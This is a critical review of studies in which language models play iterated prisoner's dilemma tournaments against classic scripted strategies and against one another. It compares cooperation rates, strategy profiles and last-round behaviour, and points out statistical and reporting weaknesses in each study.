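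More recent work offers better evidence that some models cooperate more than people. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared five small open-weight models with data from people. When partners changed between rounds, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several models cooperated more than 80% of the time. These are not leading models, and the study concludes that they are not yet reliable substitutes for human participants.

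Later work also states the claim more broadly. *Benchmarking Cooperation-Sustaining Mechanisms and LLM Agents in Social Dilemmas* cites Fontana and colleagues as finding that earlier models are especially forgiving compared with humans. The original finding applies to Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 but not Llama 3, and only when their partners defected less than 30% of the time.

The early experiments that Oskamp reviewed offer a closer human comparison, since people's cooperation in them rose gradually with the program's fixed cooperation rate. GPT-3.5's curve is the most similar to that pattern and Llama 3's is the least, even though Fontana and colleagues consider Llama 3 the most like people.

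## Tournaments that mix classic strategies and language models

Payne and Alloui-Cros put language models and scripts into one population and used the scores to decide how many copies of each player went on to the next phase. In the tests described earlier, each model played one script at a time and its score had no effect on later games.

The ten scripts, which did not include ALLC or ALLD, were TFT, suspicious TFT, generous TFT, GRIM, win-stay-lose-shift, RANDOM, Prober, the Bayesian script, Gradual and Alternator, which plays C and D in turn. Each of the first six tournaments began with 24 players: two copies of every script, two of an OpenAI model and two of a Google model. Every pair of players met in each of the five phases, for 276 matches per phase. The models' prompt contained the payoffs, the chance of the match ending after each round, the moves so far, and instructions to maximise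 their total score and give their reasoning before their move.

After each phase, the researchers divided each player type's average score per move by the average across all types present, squared the result, and multiplied it by that type's number of copies. They then rounded to whole copies. If the total fell short of 24, the top scorer received the missing places.

This rounding has large effects in a small population. A player with two copies gains another only if it scores about 12% above the average, and loses one only if it scores about 13% below. A player with seven copies gains another at 3.5% above. Small differences in score therefore have no effect at the start, but a player with many copies can grow from a slight advantage.

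The researchers ran each tournament once. The table shows how many copies of each player were left in the fifth phase. The older models are GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer ones are GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since superseded all four.

| Player (two copies at the start) | Older models, 10% ending chance | Older, 25% | Newer, 10% | Newer, 25% | Newer, 75% | Newer, 10%, RANDOM added each phase |
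|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Bayesian | 3 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| GRIM | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| TFT | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Generous TFT | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Suspicious TFT | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Gradual | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Alternator | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
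| Prober | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| RANDOM | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Payne and Alloui-Cros call the 25% condition an "equilibrium sweet spot" because the population barely changed. Under their rule, a population that never changes means only that every score stayed between 13% below and 12% above the average.

### What the ending chances reward

Ending chances of 10, 25 and 75% correspond to continuation probabilities of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. The thresholds are 2/3 for TFT and 1/2 for GRIM, so steady cooperation is the best response to either strategy only in the first two conditions. At 0.75, cooperating with TFT earns an expected 12 points a match, only slightly more than the 11.4 from alternating between D and C.

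| Tournament | Gemini cooperated | OpenAI cooperated | Gemini points per move (rank) | OpenAI points per move (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% | 2.543 (8th) | 2.669 (7th) |
| Older models, 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | 2.560 (9th) | 2.565 (7th) |
| Newer models, 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 2.793 (7th) | 2.803 (6th) |
| Newer models, 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 2.718 (4th) | 2.657 (8th) |
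| Newer models, 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 2.207 (4th) | 2.171 (7th) |
| Newer models, 10%, RANDOM added | 84.4% | 87.3% | 2.825 (7th) | 2.745 (8th) |

In the 75% condition, Gemini 2.5 Flash played almost exactly the way the incentives favor. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than it had in the longer games and had no copies left by the third phase, when TFT and generous TFT had also disappeared. From the fourth phase on, Gemini and suspicious TFT, which both open by defecting, held all 24 places.

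Gemini took over the tournament and OpenAI's model was eliminated, yet their scores per move were close and Gemini ranked only fourth, probably because the averages cover different phases. In the opening round of a phase-one match, a player that defected earned 4.0 to 4.3 points on average, depending on how the Bayesian script opens, and one that cooperated earned 2.1 to 2.3. By the fourth phase, Gemini had only defectors left to play and could earn little more than 1 point a move, which lowered its overall average. OpenAI's model was out by then, so its average includes none of those later phases.

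Other models have not shown Gemini's sensitivity to the chance that the game will end. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), when the continuation probability rose from 0.5 to 0.75, people's cooperation rate rose from 27.4% to 37.6%, while the language models' rate fell slightly, from 38.4% to 37.8%.

### The models' "fingerprints"

Payne and Alloui-Cros use the term "strategic fingerprint" for what this report calls a conditional cooperation profile. The table gives the newer models' chance of cooperating after each state. In the last three rows, the models mostly played one another.

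| Model and tournament | after CC | after CD | after DC | after DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 10% | 0.992 | 0.155 | 0.333 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI, 25% | 0.995 | 0.185 | 0.559 | 0.160 |
| OpenAI, 75% | 1.000 | 0.167 | no cases | no cases |
| Gemini, 10% | 0.992 | 0.034 | 0.202 | 0.083 |
| Gemini, 25% | 0.981 | 0.017 | 0.128 | 0.122 |
| Gemini, 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI, mostly models | 0.996 | 0.473 | 0.323 | 0.163 |
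| Gemini, mostly models | 0.992 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.151 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, mostly models | 0.987 | 0.626 | 0.647 | 0.397 |

In the 10% tournament, both models played close to GRIM. They kept cooperating after mutual cooperation but seldom cooperated again after any defection. OpenAI's model was more lenient, but it still answered about 85% of betrayals with a defection, so "broadly trusting" describes it much better in the 75% tournament than in the longer games. The 75% figures come from very few cases because most matches ended after one round. For example, OpenAI's 0.167 after CD represents one cooperative move out of six.

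The profiles also changed with the opponents. With the same 10% ending chance, OpenAI's model returned to cooperation after 15.5% of betrayals in the mixed population and after 47.3% when it mostly played other models. A profile measured against one set of opponents may therefore poorly predict play against another.

### The reasons the models gave

The models wrote a short rationale for each of 31,949 moves. Two other language models, a Gemini Flash model and Claude 3 Haiku, then coded a random tenth of these rationales for whether they mentioned how long the match might last and whether they contained a hypothesis about the opponent. The two coders agreed in 84% of cases on the first question and 87% on the second. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.75 and 0.60. On the second question, Gemini counted only explicit claims about the opponent's type, while Claude counted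 any reaction to the opponent's past moves.

In one of the paper's tables, the Gemini players mentioned the time horizon in about 95% of rationales and the OpenAI players in 76%. Another table, which breaks the coding down by tournament, implies lower overall rates of about 70% and 58%. Gemini's rate is higher in both tables. In the 75% tournament, Gemini mentioned the horizon in 146 of 148 rationales and OpenAI's model in three of ten.

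Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that this reasoning produced the moves. Their best evidence comes from cases where a model's move fits a mistake in its reasoning rather than the facts. In the only coded case where Gemini mentioned the horizon in the 75% tournament and still cooperated, it had calculated that the match would last four rounds on average, when the correct figure is 1.33. In another match, OpenAI's model cooperated after writing that both players had always cooperated, although RANDOM had defected in the previous round.

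The statistical evidence is weaker. After a defection, OpenAI's model retaliated 76.2% of the time when its rationale discussed the opponent and never when it did not. But a rationale for retaliating almost has to mention what the opponent did, and Claude's standard counts that as modelling the opponent. The coding would therefore produce much of this correlation even if the reasoning did not cause the move. Rerunning the same positions with the rationale removed or altered would test causation more directly.

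### When the models mostly met one another

The seventh tournament had four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku (also since superseded), the Bayesian script and RANDOM, with a 10% chance that a match would end after each round. Gemini cooperated in 92.5% of its moves, GPT-4o mini in 95.7% and Claude in 95.8%. The rates for Gemini and GPT-4o mini were 7 or 8 percentage points higher than in the mixed population.

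Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Gemini plays nicely once it realises that its opponents are not simple automatons. But the change in partners could account for most of the increase in cooperation without any such realisation. Alternator, Prober and suspicious TFT, which all defect unprovoked, were absent, and RANDOM fell from four copies to one after the first phase. A player that faces fewer defections spends more of its rounds in mutual cooperation (CC), and Gemini cooperated after 99.2% of CC rounds in both tournaments.

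Gemini and the Bayesian script finished with six copies each, Claude with five and OpenAI's model with three. OpenAI's model and Claude cooperated at almost the same rate, so something else must explain their different results. It could be chance, since there was only one run.

### Why survival depends on the pool

The two 10% tournaments, one with older models and one with newer ones, used the same scripts, and only four of the 24 starting players differed. With the older models, win-stay-lose-shift and GRIM took 11 of the 24 places. With the newer ones, neither gained any copies, and the Bayesian script rose from two to seven. Payne and Alloui-Cros link this to Gemini, whose older version defected more often and so let those two scripts do well.

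Chance probably contributed to the newer Gemini's higher score too, because match lengths were random. It averaged 37.65 points a match over 20 matches against win-stay-lose-shift, compared with 29.34 for the older one, and the researchers credit the better model. No player can earn more than 3n + 2 points from that script in n rounds, so those 20 matches must have averaged about 12 rounds or more, above the expected 9.6. Single runs can mislead in larger tournaments as well. When Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament, a program by Otto Borufsen won 31% of the time, so different random draws could easily have made it the famous winner.

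Removing one opponent from Axelrod's first tournament changes the winner, even if every other score stays the same. Rapoport and colleagues point out that two programs, by Downing and Graaskamp, largely determined the ranking of the eight "nice" ones. TFT earned 597 points against Downing's program, while the program that finished third earned 158. Without Downing's entry in their table of scores, the third-placed program wins with an average of 509 and TFT comes second with 498. Among the eight nice programs alone, TFT tied for last.

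TFT has done worse in larger fields. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* reports that it never won in 50,000 repetitions of a tournament with 176 strategies. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) drew random pools from 195 strategies for about 45,600 tournaments and found no strategy that did well across all of them. The best performers tended to cooperate about as often as the pool average.

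That finding makes it hard to treat a model's survival as a measure of its strategic ability. A very cooperative model does well in a cooperative pool, and Payne and Alloui-Cros's pool had no strategy that always defects, which would have punished leniency, and none that always cooperates, which would have rewarded exploitation. An earlier version of Glynatsi's study, *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020), found that defecting strategies won when the chance of a match ending after each round was above 10%. The stable tournaments with a 25% ending chance do not contradict this, because they included no strategy that always defects.

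### A larger field and partners that change rules

A model's result would depend less on any one script if the tournament included many more. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) tested language models against 240 classic strategies. One version of the game lasted 50 rounds, a length the players knew, and the other had a 5% chance of ending after each round. They repeated every pairing with 20 random seeds, which is clearly better than a single run. They do not name the models, but any available in September 2025 have since been superseded.

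Singh and colleagues report that the models matched or outperformed the best classic strategies, with an average advantage of "12.6 wins per round". They don't explain how a player can have more than one win per round. Wins are also a poor measure in this game, since even tit-for-tat never wins a match. A model could win matches by defecting and still earn fewer points overall than a cooperator.

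The study's more unusual test replaces one script with another in the middle of a match. The combined rule is still a script, but the subject's best response may change at the switch. How many points a subject loses by responding late depends on the direction of the switch. Suppose a 50-round match switches after round 25. If the partner goes from TFT to ALLD, a subject that keeps cooperating loses 1 point for each round it takes to notice. If the partner goes from ALLD to TFT and the subject keeps defecting, TFT copies it and looks exactly like ALLD, so the subject earns 25 points in the second half. A subject that starts cooperating right after the switch and defects only in the last round earns 74.

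Singh and colleagues label the partner's phases "Coop", "Defect" and "Competitive". After a change from Coop to Defect, the models' cooperation fell by about 20% and then slowly recovered. They measure adaptation by the number of rounds a player takes to recover, but going back to cooperating with a partner that now always defects only loses points. If their Coop partner always cooperated (ALLC), defecting was the best response both before and after the switch, so the switch required no adaptation.

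Ten people also played the same kind of match, but the paper's accounts of the result conflict. According to the abstract, the models rival or surpass human adaptability, while the introduction describes them as worse than humans. In the results table, the best model takes 3.7 rounds to recover and people take 5.4, but the table gives recovery times even for partners that never switched. It also lists an average payoff of 4.25 for the model against fixed strategies, with a cooperation rate of 81.4%. If that payoff is points per round, it is impossible, because a player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.37. The design is worth repeating, but these numbers don't settle whether models or people adapt faster.

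### Newer models that write their own strategies

A tournament with more recent models also shows the effect of the starting population. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote whole strategies instead of choosing individual moves. For each style of prompt, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into code. Populations of 12 players then evolved until one attitude had taken over, with 500 runs per condition.

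With Claude's strategies and a plain prompt, the aggressive attitude took over in 2% of runs that started with four players of each kind. It took over in 12% when eight of the 12 players started aggressive, and in 60% when 10% of moves were also flipped at random.

Zúñiga Bolívar finds the same difference between companies as Payne and Alloui-Cros, with Gemini aggressive and OpenAI's models cooperative, but the result depends on the prompt. With the plain prompt and an even start, aggressive strategies took over in 2% of runs for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. When the models first criticised and rewrote their own strategies, the rates were 21% for Gemini and 4% for GPT.

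## Twenty-five models against thirteen scripts

The studies covered so far tested a handful of models each. In April 2026 Affonso published a much broader test, in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 games, many of them against scripts. Affonso's main claim is that the models compete and coordinate in much the same way but differ 48-fold in how often they cooperate. The data support large differences between models, but several of the headline figures compare models that faced different partners.

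### The games, prompts and partners

The 38 games range from auctions to bargaining. Ten are cooperation games, and four of those are prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. The table shows what a subject can earn against TFT in ten rounds of each dilemma, calculated from the payoffs.

| Version | T, R, P, S | Cooperate, then defect in round ten | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 4, 3, 2, 0 | 31 | 31 |
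| Canonical | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Medium | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 33 | 33 |
| Harsh | 7, 3, 1, 0 | 34 | 38 |

The harsh version breaks the usual condition that 2R > T + S. Two players who took turns defecting would average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 from steady cooperation. Against TFT, a subject can score 38 points by alternating between cooperation and defection, starting with cooperation. A model that cooperates half the time in this game may therefore be playing better than one that almost always cooperates.

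The other six cooperation games include three public goods games, a shared restaurant bill and a bar that is worth visiting only when it isn't crowded. Affonso averages cooperation over all ten games, although the paper's first figure labels the results as prisoner's dilemma rates. Players in the public goods games can contribute from 0 to 10 tokens, and Affonso does not explain how many tokens count as cooperating.

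The prompt described the payoffs in sentences and gave the full history and the number of rounds, which was ten in most games. Each trial labeled the two moves with one of six pairs of neutral letters, such as J and F, and the order of the options varied at random from round to round. These steps guard against a model favoring a particular letter or the first option listed. According to the supplement, however, the letter for cooperating could also change between rounds. That would make a history written in letters hard to follow, and the sample prompt appears to keep the letters fixed.

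The thirteen scripts for the cooperation games are ALLC, ALLD, RANDOM, TFT, suspicious TFT, generous TFT, GRIM, win-stay-lose-shift, reverse TFT, mirror, anti-mirror, gradual and soft majority. Soft majority cooperates if the subject has cooperated more than half the time.

Sixteen mostly cheaper models played these scripts, one another and copies of themselves, with five trials planned for each combination of model, partner and game. Nine frontier models, which cost much more to run, played only the scripts, with one trial for each combination.

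### How often the models cooperated

The table shows twelve of the 25 models and labels those in the nine-model group "scripts". The two columns after the overall rate give a model's chance of cooperating after its partner cooperated and after its partner defected. All rates are percentages.

| Model | Partners | Games | Cooperated | After partner's C | After partner's D | Affonso's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
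| Claude Opus 4.6 | scripts | 72 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | strict reciprocator |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | scripts | 90 | 70.9 | 91.7 | 4.1 | strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Pro | scripts | 61 | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | grudge-holder |
| GPT-4.1 | scripts | 68 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | scripts | 56 | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | grudge-holder |
| GPT-5.3 | scripts | 90 | 23.0 | 34.0 | 1.8 | weak reciprocator |
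| Gemini 3 Flash | scripts and models | 549 | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 | grudge-holder |
| GPT-4o Mini | scripts and models | 439 | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 | moderate reciprocator |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | scripts and models | 528 | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 | strict reciprocator |
| Llama 3.3 70B | scripts and models | 346 | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 | anti-reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Mini | scripts and models | 414 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 2.8 | unconditional defector |
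| GPT-5 Nano | scripts and models | 378 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | unconditional defector |

The 48-fold gap is between Opus 4.6, one of the nine models that played only scripts, and GPT-5 Nano, one of the other sixteen. Among the nine, the highest rate is about three times the lowest. Among the sixteen, the highest is about 38 times the lowest, mainly because GPT-5 Nano's rate is close to zero.

In the published counts, Opus 4.6's partners cooperated in 72% of rounds one to nine, and GPT-5 Nano's in 31%. If Opus 4.6's partners had also cooperated only 31% of the time, and it had responded to them at the two rates in the table, it would have cooperated in about 38% of rounds. That is still about 26 times GPT-5 Nano's rate. Neither this ratio nor the unadjusted one is exact, because scripts like TFT defect more against a subject that defects, so GPT-5 Nano's own defections partly caused its partners'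 low cooperation rate.

The same problem affects the comparison among Anthropic's models. Affonso finds that the company's four frontier models cooperate about 30 percentage points more than its two cheaper Haiku models, and suggests that Anthropic's training makes more capable models more cooperative. But Haiku 4.5's partners cooperated in only 50% of the rounds it responded to. If they had cooperated as often as Opus 4.6's partners did, and Haiku 4.5 had still cooperated at the same rates after cooperation and after defection, it would have cooperated in about 51% of rounds after the first instead of 37%, closing almost half of its gap with Opus 4.6.

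Affonso calls the developer the "dominant predictor" of how much a model cooperates. Anthropic's frontier models cooperated 69.0 to 71.5% of the time, more than any other frontier model that played only scripts. Among the other developers' models, the developer is a poor predictor of the rate. OpenAI's eight models range from 1.5 to 53.7%, and Google's six from 8.3 to 56.8%. Calculated from the 25 published rates, the developer's share of the variation between models is about 40%. Sorting the models at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average.

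Reasoning before answering made little difference to cooperation rates for the two models that played both with and without it. Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8% of moves without extended reasoning and 39.3% with it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 28.5% and 26.5%.

### Changes between model generations

Affonso reports that the cooperation rate of OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive generations, while that of Google's models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Both trends depend on which models the comparison includes.

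The OpenAI figures run from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano, a smaller class of model. Within each class, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 38.5% to 6.3% across the Mini models and from 15.1% to 1.5% across the Nano models. But GPT-5.4, a larger and later model, cooperated in 48.4% of its moves against scripts, and the full-size GPT-5 cooperated in nine out of ten rounds with other language models in an experiment described in the first section. The decline therefore looks specific to small models.

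GPT-5 Mini defected about twice as often as GPT-4o Mini, in 93.7% of its moves compared with 49.7%. Affonso also warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently", but 33 is the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate to GPT-5 Nano's.

The rise in cooperation among Google's models ends with Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. The later Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated in only 35.7% of moves, compared with 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, and their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. This comparison is fairer than most because both models played only scripts, though they did not complete the same number of games.

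In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) later gave every model the same mix of partners. The models played 20 rounds against an extortionate and a generous script of the kind that Press and Dyson's work introduced. The experiment also varied what the models were told about the partner's reputation and showed them pictures of the partner's face after each round. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 56.7% of rounds, GPT-5.2 in 54.4% and Gemini 3 in 52.3%. The script mattered far more than the model, as on average the three cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with the generous script and 17.7% with the extortionate one.

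de Melo and colleagues also tested three older models, and here OpenAI's rate rose between generations, from 42.9% for GPT-4o to 54.4% for GPT-5.2. The older models had a weakness that could distort their scores. In a game where cooperating always pays more, they cooperated only about 60% of the time, whereas the three newer ones did so every time. Some of the change between generations may therefore come from newer models understanding the payoffs better.

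### The last round

Because the prompt gave the number of rounds, the last round shows whether a model cooperates when its partner can no longer respond. The table gives the cooperation rate (%) in three of the ten rounds.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
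| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Affonso sorts these patterns into three types. "Terminal cooperators" cooperate in more than half of last rounds, "strategic exploiters" drop from above 50% cooperation in round nine to below 10% in round ten, and "unconditional defectors" stay below 20% throughout. Three models in the table fit none of these definitions. Sonnet 4.5 falls between the first two types, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stop cooperating in round ten but were already below 50% in round nine.

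Opus 4.6 cooperated in 41 of 72 last rounds (56.9%), a figure that combines games against partners that had cooperated with games against partners that had defected all along. If the model responded in round ten at its usual rates, cooperating with nearly every partner that had just cooperated and almost none that had just defected, its partners would have cooperated in round nine in about 59% of games. The result from de Melo and colleagues fits this, since Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated with the generous script in the last round and generally defected against the extortionate one.

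Affonso suggests that these models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, though they may simply not apply backward induction. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against the first explanation. It found that recent models consistently defect in dilemmas played only once, where a model that valued cooperation for its own sake should still cooperate. If the Claude models also defect in single games, their last-round cooperation is better described as reciprocating the partner's earlier moves.

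A model might also cooperate in the last round because it expects its partner to make the same choice. Za, Panos and Čuhel found in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a copy of themselves. A script's last-round choice has no such link to the model's. To test this explanation, researchers could tell the model that its partner is a fixed program and see whether it still cooperates in round ten.

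Gemini 3 Pro's play, which Affonso calls exploitative, is the best response to several of the scripts, including TFT and GRIM in the canonical game. Gemini also sometimes cooperates in the last round. In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, Gemini 3 always did so with a generous partner that had a good reputation. When the partner's reputation was bad, Gemini 3 cooperated more if the partner's face had shown joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the model.

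The two studies judge last-round cooperation differently. Affonso regards the Claude models as the safer partners because they don't defect against a cooperator in the last round. De Melo and colleagues point out that somebody who knew which model they faced could defect in the last round and go unpunished. Both are right, but Affonso's point matters to the model's partner, and de Melo's to the person the model plays for.

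### Retaliation, forgiveness and the four types

Affonso's main text sorts models by how they respond to cooperation and defection into four types: strict reciprocators, grudge-holders, unconditional defectors and one anti-reciprocator. The supplement adds moderate and weak reciprocators, which together account for eight of the 25 models.

A strict reciprocator cooperates after more than 60% of its partner's cooperative moves and less than 10% of its partner's defections. A grudge-holder meets the same first condition but cooperates after less than 3% of defections. GPT-4.1 cooperates after 1.5% of defections, which makes it a grudge-holder by these rules, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator. Gemini 3 Pro cooperates after 2.8% and is listed as a grudge-holder.

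These labels rest on small counts. Opus 4.6 cooperated after 8 of 179 defections, Gemini 3 Pro after 5 of 181 and GPT-4.1 after 3 of 195. Affonso considers Opus 4.6 close to TFT and Gemini 3 Pro close to GRIM, though their counts differ by only three cooperative moves. The gap is clearer for Gemini 3 Flash, which cooperated after 0.3% of 1,875 defections, but even a rate of zero cannot distinguish TFT from GRIM.

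Defecting in the last round also lowers a model's scores. Gemini 3 Pro defected in all 61 of its last rounds, whatever its partner had just done. If its partners cooperated in round nine about as often as in earlier rounds, leaving out round ten would raise its rate of returning cooperation from 77.5% to about 87%. Its forgiveness rate would rise to about 3.1%, enough to classify it as a strict reciprocator.

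The choice of scripts also affects the forgiveness rate. A subject that plays TFT for ten rounds against each of the thirteen scripts would respond to a defection about 27 times, assuming that mirror, anti-mirror, gradual and soft majority all open with C. Nine of those responses would be against ALLD, five against reverse TFT, four against anti-mirror and four or five against RANDOM, and forgiving any of these partners only loses points. The other five would be against suspicious TFT, the only one of these partners that rewards forgiveness. A model that learned which partners don't reward forgiveness would therefore score as unforgiving in this pool, even if it forgave every partner that was likely to reciprocate.

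Affonso's published chart avoids this pooling by showing how often each model cooperated with each script in the canonical game. Anthropic's frontier models cooperated with ALLC in every round, so they never exploited it, and cooperated far less with ALLD. These results come from a single ten-round game between each model and each script.

Two of the other labels are too strong. Affonso describes unconditional defectors as playing the same way whatever their partner does. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash both have this label, but they respond to their partners, even though they defect most of the time. GPT-5 Mini cooperated after 10.5% of its partners' cooperative moves and 2.8% of their defections, and Gemini 2.0 Flash after 12.5% and 6.1%, each over several thousand rounds.

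Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%). Reverse TFT and anti-mirror, two of Affonso's own scripts, follow an extreme version of this pattern, though Affonso concludes that the pattern matches no known rule and that any partner could exploit it by defecting. With the canonical payoffs and these rates, Llama would average 0.78 points a round against a constant defector, only 0.22 less than if it always defected. A model that forgave half of all defections would lose more than twice as much.

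### Trial counts that do not add up

Affonso gives a total of 51,906 trials. The table of models matches this total, listing 47,969 trials for the sixteen-model group and 3,937 for the nine frontier models. The text instead gives 54,560 and about 3,300, which add up to 57,860. The seven frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI account for 3,297 trials, so Affonso may have written the text before adding Google's two models.

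More seriously, the groups do not seem to have completed the same tests. With one trial per combination, each frontier model should have played the same number of cooperation games, but the numbers range from 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 90 for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Unreadable answers affected less than 1% of trials, too few to account for the difference. If the missing games were mostly against friendly or mostly against hostile scripts, their absence would shift a model's average. The cheaper models ran five trials per combination, so each should have played at least 450 cooperation games, five times Sonnet 4.6's 90, not counting any games against other models. Nine of the sixteen played fewer.

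Affonso lists El Farol, the bar game, among the games with twenty rounds. But the published counts contain exactly nine responses to a partner's move for every cooperation game, which fits only ten-round games. So either El Farol ran for ten rounds or the rates leave it out.

This doesn't remove the large differences, such as the one between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano, but it makes gaps of a few points between frontier models too uncertain to rank them by.

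### Models replaced since April 2026

Most of the models Affonso tested from the three largest developers now have successors, and some are no longer available. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Sonnet 4.5 was retired on 30 November 2026 and Opus 4.5 will be retired on 22 January 2027. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 remain available, although Anthropic has since released version 5.5 of all three lines. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the original GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, and recommends GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna instead. GitHub (2026) announced that it would drop Gemini 3.1 Pro from its Copilot coding assistant on 1 September and suggested using Gemini 3.6 Flash instead.

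Nobody appears to have published a later run of the battery. Zúñiga Bolívar tested newer models, but they wrote whole strategies, so those results are not comparable with Affonso's rates. Affonso's rates therefore describe models from early 2026 and earlier, and the large changes between versions are a good reason not to apply them to later models.

A new run would be most useful if it included some of the old models, because a tester could then separate changes in the models from changes in the procedure. Affonso has released the code and data, and Anthropic has promised to keep Opus 4.6 available until at least 5 February 2027.

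## What a reasoning model believes about its scripted opponent

Because a script's rule is known, a tester can ask a subject what kind of partner it faces and check the answer. Earlier tests did this only indirectly. GPT-4 correctly predicted the moves of a script that took turns, and Payne and Alloui-Cros counted how often models discussed their opponents in their written reasons. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Chaipat Tirapongprasert, Rajarshi Das and Parijat Dube questioned a model after every sentence of its reasoning. They use "belief" narrowly to mean the probability the model gives to each answer when asked which of five scripts it is playing.

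### The game

The subject was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter open-weight model from early 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It played 50 games against each of ALLC, ALLD, RANDOM (which cooperates with 50% probability), TFT and GRIM, with the usual points. The prompt showed the last ten rounds, labelled the moves Cooperate and Defect, and described the partner as "a fixed opponent". Every game lasted 30 rounds, but the model was told that each round had a 70% chance of being followed by another.

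The 70% continuation probability affects which moves count as mistakes. It is just above 2/3, the minimum at which steady cooperation is a best response to TFT. If TFT is about to cooperate, a single defection loses the subject only 0.1 expected points. If TFT is about to defect because the subject has just defected, defecting again loses 1.1. The researchers treat cooperation as the best move against TFT in both situations.

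### How the researchers measured belief

They split each round's reasoning into sentences and cut the text off after each one. At every cut, they ended the reasoning and asked the model, in multiple-choice form, which of the five scripts it faced and whether it would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave to each option letter, which produced one curve for belief and one for the move, both starting before any reasoning. The questions were not part of the game, so they could not influence later rounds.

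In round 14 of a game against ALLC, for example, the model spent its first ten sentences repeating the prompt. The probability of ALLC began to rise at about the eleventh sentence, where the model wrote that the opponent had cooperated in "almost all rounds". It then went up and down as the model reread the history, and settled after sentence 34, where the model wrote that the opponent had always cooperated regardless of the model's choice. About five sentences later, the probability of defecting jumped and stayed high.

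To find out which sentences mattered, the researchers deleted them one at a time and measured how much the model's word predictions changed in each later sentence. Nearby sentences affect each other more, so they counted a dependency only when the effect was at least eight times the average for sentences the same distance apart. In round 14, deleting the eleventh sentence changed the predictions in the later sentences where the model settled on its belief about the opponent. Across all the games, most of the reasoning consisted of reviewing the history, forming and checking a guess about the opponent, and calculating payoffs.

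Individual links of this kind are uncertain. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) had used a similar method on the same model with maths problems, and compared it with a slower method that regenerated the rest of the reasoning 100 times from each sentence. The two methods' results were positively correlated for 19 of 20 pieces of reasoning, but the average correlation was only 0.20.

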